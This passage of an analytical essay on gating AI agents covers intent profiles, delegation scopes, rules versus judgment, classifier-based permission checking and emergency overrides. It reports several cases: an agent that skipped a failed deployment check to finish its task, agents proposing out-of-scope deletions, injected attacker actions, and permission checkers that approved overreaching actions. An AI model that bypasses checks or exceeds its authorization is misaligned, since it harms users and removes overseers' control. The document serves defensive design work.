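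An intent profile describes an agent's standing job instead of one request. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compile it from the organization's policies, the agent's role and its developers' configuration. If these conflict, the policies override the role, and the role overrides the configuration. The profile covers the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its tools, which data it may use and what it must refuse. A request to analyze a malicious prompt fits the profile of a security agent but not that of a travel agent.

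If an agent takes actions a₁ to a_T, each in a context hₜ, it preserves the intent in profile P when

∀t: C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1

where C is 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. This has the form of a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite step. But nobody has an algorithm for C. It stands for a judgment about whether an action suits the agent's purpose in that context, and Copty and colleagues only approximate it. They offer no formal guarantee, and they assume that the policies behind the profile are genuine but not that they are complete.

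They offer evidence that the description helps. In one test, a detector had to label 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents as legitimate, out of scope, abusive or malicious. Its average score rose from 45% to 79% when it was given an intent profile in place of the agent's raw policies and configuration. The score reflects both how many cases of each kind the detector finds and how well it avoids false labels. The gain was largest for requests that were out of scope but not hostile, where the score rose from 8% to 76%. In a separate test on more than 10,000 recorded runs, the detector ranked a run that had gone wrong above one that had not 94.9% of the time with the profile, and 89.7% of the time with only the raw configuration. This is useful for a warning system, but a gate built on the detector would still block some legitimate requests and allow some it should stop.

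Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, is concerned with agents that hand work to other agents. A signed envelope travels with the session and sets out its scope,

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R contains the permitted resources, A the permitted kinds of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the pairs of actions that may not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both of them combines the scope S₁ being passed on with the scope S₂ of the receiving agent's role:

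S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but not the reverse. The envelope also includes a budget for potential damage, and Muruaga proves that the resources an agent could harm never increase from one delegation to the next. The user can also declare a task, which narrows the scope further but may lift a prohibition on a particular pair.

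The list X contains pairs of permissions that are harmless alone and harmful together. If "read confidential data" and "send outside the company" are a listed pair, a session that has done one cannot do the other. Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that every such outcome requires at least one listed pair and that the software processes requests one at a time. In his test of 544 simulated data thefts, the complete list blocked all of them, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

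To test the envelope without relying on a model's good behavior, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate for leaking data fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records or plans. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the task itself, such as creating a calendar event while the agent was doing work that involved similar changes. With the envelope in place, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person's approval for high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when it refused them. Because the history resets with each session, an attacker can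 also spread a forbidden combination over two sessions.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), lists the conditions on which such systems depend, including accurate rules, trustworthy context and correct models of what each tool does. In Jackson's terms, these belong to E, the assumptions that connect what the software enforces to what its owner wants. Zhou and Zhang add that a declaration can go out of date while work is in progress. While an approved message waits in a queue, the recipient's address may change or the approver may withdraw consent. A gate that checked the message only when it entered the queue would still let it through.

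### Three classes of gating purpose

Some purposes are fully formal because they concern only events that a system records. Examples include shipping only the approved version, keeping total spending under $200 and preventing any session from sending anything outside after it reads confidential files. If such a purpose is a safety property, a gate can enforce it completely, as long as the monitor sees every relevant step, can prevent the forbidden one and is safe from tampering. For example, a script that read the right field would have been enough to stop the four changes that Bashi AI merged without a passing check. A few formal purposes need other tools, such as a second copy of the program for comparison, and no gate can enforce some others, such as a deadline.

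Other purposes can be written as formal rules once someone declares the task correctly. If a declaration had limited Claude's task at Anthropic to giving someone read access to billing data, a simple comparison would have shown that the administrator role was excessive. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to European privacy law. Privacy experts declare facts about each case, such as the legal basis for using the data and whether the people concerned know the purpose. Software then works out whether a particular use is lawful, and the declarations expire periodically so that the experts have to review them.

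Under this arrangement, a person makes one declaration per task instead of judging every action. This leaves a tired person fewer decisions to make, but one mistaken declaration can let through many bad actions. The declaration has to be detailed enough to separate the task from its misuse, but if it settled every detail in advance, the agent would have nothing to decide. Muruaga's declarations were not detailed enough in the 14 cases where the attack and the task used the same kind of action.

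The remaining purposes depend on facts that no record contains. GitHub's records do not show whether Manji or a session decided on an approval, or whether E1 understood a change. Better records sometimes help. If Zabriskie had counted page errors in production, a machine could have largely checked whether the page worked. But a record of how long a reviewer kept a change open does not show that the reviewer understood it, and even a complete log of the doctor's actions may not show his motive. For such purposes, a gate can only require a record of somebody's judgment.

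## Gating purposes that need judgment when the case arises

A recorded judgment gives a gate's owner less certainty than a formal rule, so the owner needs a reason not to write a better rule. The argument for judgment runs as follows:

1. Some gating purposes depend on facts that no record contains.
2. Cases will arise that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.
3. People and agents who want to get through a gate will find cases that the rule missed.
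4. Therefore somebody has to decide some cases when they arise.

The third premise does not require bad intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check. The agent retried with an option that skipped the check, apparently just to finish its task.

The premises establish that a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. An owner could accept those errors, or forbid the whole class of action, as a hospital does when it bars doctors from referring patients to their own practices. The conclusion therefore depends on a further premise, that for some gates judging each case when it arises works better than either alternative, even after counting the time and resources it takes and the mistakes it leads to.

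### Vehicles in the park and sleepers in the station

Lawyers have long argued about the second premise. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the dispute is about whether the word fits the facts. Hart wrote that in such cases "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and a sound decision draws on some idea of what the rule ought to be.

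A software check doesn't flag cases in the penumbra. Its author had to define "vehicle" in advance, perhaps without thinking of toys, so it returns yes or no for a toy car just as it does for a truck. Nobody then decides whether the rule should cover the toy car, as Hart thought someone must.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core depends on purpose. He asked what the park rule means for a group of patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it will not run anyone over or disturb the peace.

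His other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. falls asleep sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law.

A sensor that detected sleep would report the passenger and miss the man with the blanket. If staying awake were a gate condition, the man with the blanket would have met it while defeating its purpose. These cases are a problem for a gate's owner who hopes to automate the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person, because a test would not flag the truck or the passenger as doubtful. Somebody has to notice that the result makes no sense.

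Hart's position still has force, partly because rules are useful when people can rely on them. A reviewer who may waive any condition that seems pointless has in effect replaced all the rules with personal judgment. One compromise is to let reviewers block a change that meets every rule, but not approve one that breaks a rule. The station could then turn away the man with the blanket, but the snoring passenger would still pay the fine. At a deployment gate, the same arrangement can block an urgent repair because it breaks a rule.

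### The cost of deciding in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between them as an economic one. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes its content before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves part of its content to whoever judges the case. Lawmakers work out what is reasonable once when they write a rule, but under a standard drivers and courts have to work it out in each case. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often.

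A simplified formula expresses the comparison. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, n the number of cases, r the cost per case of applying the rule, and s the cost per case of judging under the standard, with the cost of mistakes included in both r and s. The rule is cheaper when

F + n·r < n·s, or n > F / (s − r)

provided that s is greater than r. Suppose a company spends 20 hours writing and testing a rule for one routine kind of database change. The rule then takes no time to apply, a reviewer would need half an hour per change, and both make equally costly mistakes. The rule pays for itself after 40 changes. If the company merges two customer databases once in ten years, a rule for that job will never repay the effort.

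Kaplow separates this choice from how detailed a law should be, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex. Unlike a court, which applies a standard after somebody has acted, a reviewer at a deployment gate applies it beforehand. This can prevent the harm but delays every good change.

Contracts raise the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give AI systems with the contracts people make with each other. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

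Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot think of everything, writing more terms costs money, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect someone with better information to fill them later. That is a reason for a gate's owner to rely on judgment even when they could write a longer rule, because the person at the gate may know things that the rule's author could not have known.

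Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the gaps with a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A ban on breaking anything would fix this case, but it would be wrong if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, though it might be right if the vase were sacred to them.

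### Whether more rules would close the gap

Owners can learn from each failure, so a set of rules might improve until it leaves almost nothing to judgment. Owners can often fix individual faults this way. For example, Bashi AI's merge script now reads the right field, and Zabriskie's tests now fail when a page raises an error.

But every new rule has to work alongside the old ones. Anthropic ships its auto-mode classifier with more than twenty default rules about what to block, and even twenty rules form 190 pairs, any of which may conflict in some case. Each rule also blocks some harmless actions, so its author has to add exceptions, which also need checking.

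Rules that match the text of a command are especially brittle. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule may miss a command written in an unexpected form. Even when a rule matches perfectly, the text may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a command for clearing out old build files and recompiling a program. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" means, so the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another.

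Their remedy, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the effects. A separate model compares the effects with the user's task, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On 682 tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. On 102 tasks that hid the harmful code inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built both the system and the second set of tasks, but the advantage makes sense because five of the other systems judged a command without seeing what it did, and the sixth showed the agent a summary of its changes but left the agent to assess them.

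Better records like these reduce the number of cases that need judgment, but some remain because one user may need the same files that another wants deleted. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it blocks network access.

Extra rules can even make the unmeasured part of a job worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on employees with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. An employer may therefore do better by weakening the reward for the measurable task. At Zabriskie, the effort likewise went into permits instead of tests.

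### Which decisions to give to people

Human judgment may still be worth adding, even though most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. Those testers had to spot one important request among many routine ones, which makes good judgment especially hard. An owner can avoid this by choosing which decisions people face and how many.

Suppose an agent runs 300 commands a day, one of which changes production. A person who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours to review them all. If rules and isolated test environments handle the other 299, that person can spend half an hour on the production change and still save nine and a half hours.

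Sending a person fewer requests will not help if they lack the knowledge to answer them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is the ability to make the decision effective in practice, which depends on information. A manager who can refuse a database change but cannot tell what it does has only formal authority. The agent that wrote the change, or whoever summarizes it for the manager, has the real authority.

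People should therefore make the decisions that are hard to reverse, rare enough to receive attention, and dependent on information they have and the software lacks. A request for approval should state the business question directly, such as "May we permanently delete the old order numbers?" If it says only "May this command run?", the reader has to work out the consequences. Claude Code's users seem to exercise this kind of judgment when they reject plans.

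Reviewers will sometimes give wrong answers, even to well-chosen questions. The owner should compare those errors with the errors a rule would make on the same cases. A reviewer who catches only half the bad changes is still useful if no rule could catch those changes, as long as the team does not weaken its other safeguards because someone is reviewing.

### Letting a model judge

A language model can read every request without fatigue and may infer the ordinary expectations that rules leave out. Many developers already rely on one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

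Anthropic's classifier compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's messages. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about those before deciding. The classifier is meant to check whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task.

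Fixed rules surround this judgment. Anthropic describes them in its documentation, and the table gives the main layers in order.

| Layer | What happens | Can the user's request change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny and ask rules outside the classifier | A deny rule blocks a matching action, and an explicit ask rule brings up a prompt for a person | No |
| Hard prohibitions inside the classifier, such as sending secrets outside | The classifier blocks the action | No |
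| Soft prohibitions, such as deploying to production | The classifier blocks the action unless an exception applies | Yes, if the user asked for that exact action |

A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize an agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, but a direct request to overwrite it does. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to a person.

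Anthropic's own test exposed a difficulty with this distinction. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Without its second stage, it missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment.

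Independent researchers found much higher error rates on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers of three coding agents on jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key defined which objects each agent could change. The researchers then repeated the decisions with an added sentence stating those limits.

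| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the products. Under the original requests, none of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones.

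In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key limited deletion to the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Stronger models did not reliably make up for the missing information. With a stronger model, Codex's checker approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 in a repeat test with the usual model. Claude Code's out-of-scope approvals fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more authorized actions with the stronger model. The user could have supplied the missing limit in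 one sentence, which is a good reason to ask when the scope is unclear.

The experiment also partly supports the case for more rules. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, and when the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits in their instructions, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But these limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, whereas at work somebody has to think of the limits before they can be stated.

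Even when the owner states the limits, a model may weigh a prohibition against other considerations. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and medium-risk but approved 16 of them. For 15 of these, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. An owner who wants an absolute prohibition should therefore enforce it outside the model.

Models do well on clearer cases. In a validation sample for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), automated judges agreed with a human 97% of the time on whether an agent had exceeded its authority. They examined the full record after the agent had finished, which is easier than deciding beforehand. Even then, an automated judge could read the context as permission where a person read it more narrowly.

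### Who answers for a model's decision

At a gate, a company can hold reviewers to what Hart calls taking responsibility. If a reviewer approves a change that wipes out customer records, the company can ask them to explain, retrain them or take away their approval rights. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people respect a contract's unwritten terms partly because they may lose money, work or reputation if they don't, and that such outside penalties seem hard to apply to AI. A company can retrain or replace a model, but the model has no job or savings to lose.

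Some person or organization therefore has to answer for the model's approvals. The natural choice is whoever decided that the model's verdict was enough for that kind of action, so the company must know who that was. In Claude Code, an exception that one developer adds can override an organization-wide soft prohibition, and Anthropic tells organizations to put absolute bans in central settings that nobody can override. A company that doesn't track such exceptions may find, as Manji did with his approvals, that nobody can say who decided.

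A person responsible for a decision can still judge it wrongly, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. An owner can let the classifier block actions but require a named person to approve any that could do serious damage. The classifier's false alarms will cause delays. The named person remains accountable for each risky change that goes ahead, in line with Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes.

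### Emergency overrides

A gate that requires a named person's judgment can block an urgent repair when that person is asleep, or when the review takes longer than the emergency allows. Meiklejohn had to bypass his own permit gate to restore Zabriskie during a concert. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026) recommends a separate, faster path for urgent repairs, because a serious fault does more damage the longer its fix waits. It advises teams to use this path very sparingly, since it skips steps that might catch a security problem.

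That advice depends on somebody deciding honestly what is urgent. The owner could define an emergency by a recorded fact, such as more than 5% of page requests failing for five minutes. That rule would cover a blank page but not a shop that was showing customers each other's addresses without failing any requests. It would also open the fast path when a monitoring fault produced false errors. Like "vehicle", "emergency" has a penumbra of doubtful cases, and an emergency leaves little time to discuss them.

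Whether an override is worth having depends on how often people use it honestly. Suppose that waiting for review costs W in a real emergency, that skipping review costs B on average when there is no emergency, and that a share p of the claimed emergencies are real. If the risk of a hurried fix in a real emergency is small, the override does more good than harm when

p·W > (1 − p)·B, or p > B / (W + B)

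With invented costs of $50,000 for W and $10,000 for B, more than one claim in six must be real. But p can fall over time. Once engineers learn that calling a change an emergency gets it released quickly, they may do the same for changes that are merely late.

An owner can reduce the judgment needed by limiting what the override permits. Sousa and Correia present rollback as an alternative to an urgent repair, and a rule can allow rollback without anyone declaring an emergency. The fast path for new code should require a named person to declare an emergency and give a reason. An agent can prepare the repair and call for help, but it should not be able to declare the emergency, because doing so would remove an obstacle to finishing its own task.

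Somebody other than the person who used the override should then review it. This is closer to how a court applies a standard, since the engineer acts first and a colleague later decides whether there was an emergency. At Bashi AI, a few changes that bypassed the gate never got a later approval. To prevent this, the owner can set the server to refuse the team's next ordinary change until somebody records the review. The delay then comes after the urgent change, when it does less harm.

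The later review may be careless too, but a monthly count of overrides, with their stated reasons, at least lets the owner notice when emergency overrides have become routine.

### A database migration, clause by clause

Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a production database. A migration is a script that changes how a database stores information. Deciding whether an agent should run one is a good test for a gate, because some of the damage a migration causes may be permanent.

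Suppose the online shop stores each customer's address as one line of text. A new delivery company needs the postcode separately, so the owner asks an agent to split the addresses. The agent writes a migration that adds columns for street, town and postcode, fills them from the old column and then deletes the old column. The purpose of the gate is to keep this change from interrupting sales or losing information that anyone needs.

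A single approval would put all of that on one person. The table divides the gate into clauses.

| Clause | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The script that runs is the version the reviewer approved | Rule | A computer can compare the two files exactly |
| A recent backup exists, and a test restore worked | Rule | Both events leave a record |
| A rehearsal on a copy finished in two minutes and kept every customer | Rule | The clause needs only a time and a count |
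| The script changes only customer addresses | Rule, once a person has declared the task | The database can refuse access to anything else |
| The effects of the rehearsal match the request | Model, which can block but not approve | The comparison requires reading the request, and there may be thousands of changed rows |
| Nobody still needs the old column | Person | Some uses leave no trace in the shop's systems |
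| This is a good time to run it | Rule for known busy hours, person for the rest | Only the owner may know about tomorrow's television advertisement |
| The damage justifies restoring the backup | Named person on duty | Restoring it would erase orders placed since the backup |

The rules run first because they take little effort and their results are certain. A migration that fails the rehearsal never reaches the person. Like Caper, the rehearsal replaces a guess about the script's effects with a record of them. But nobody places orders on the copy, so a script that finishes quickly there may still hold up customers in production. A further rule can stop the migration if orders wait longer than a few seconds.

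The model then checks for effects that satisfy the rules but do not fit the request. If the script drops the second line of long addresses, every customer is still in the table and the count is correct, but some parcels will go out without a flat number in the address. The model may detect this in the before-and-after comparison. If the owner expects more migrations like this, they can add a rule to check that the new columns together contain all the text of the old one.

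The gate prompts the owner only at that point to say whether anything outside the shop's own software still uses the old address column. The model can help by listing every program that reads the column. After the owner answers, an automated job receives the production credential and runs the approved script. The agent does not hold the credential.

The shop can make the owner's decision easier by splitting the migration. Adding and filling the new columns destroys nothing, so the rules and the model's check can be enough for that part. If the shop often makes such additions, good rules for them are worth the time, by Kaplow's comparison. The deletion can wait a month while the database logs every use of the old column.

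If nothing reads the column in that time, the shop has better evidence that it is safe to delete. But an accountant who exports the addresses once a year for the tax return would not appear in the log, and the owner may be the only person who knows to ask about that.
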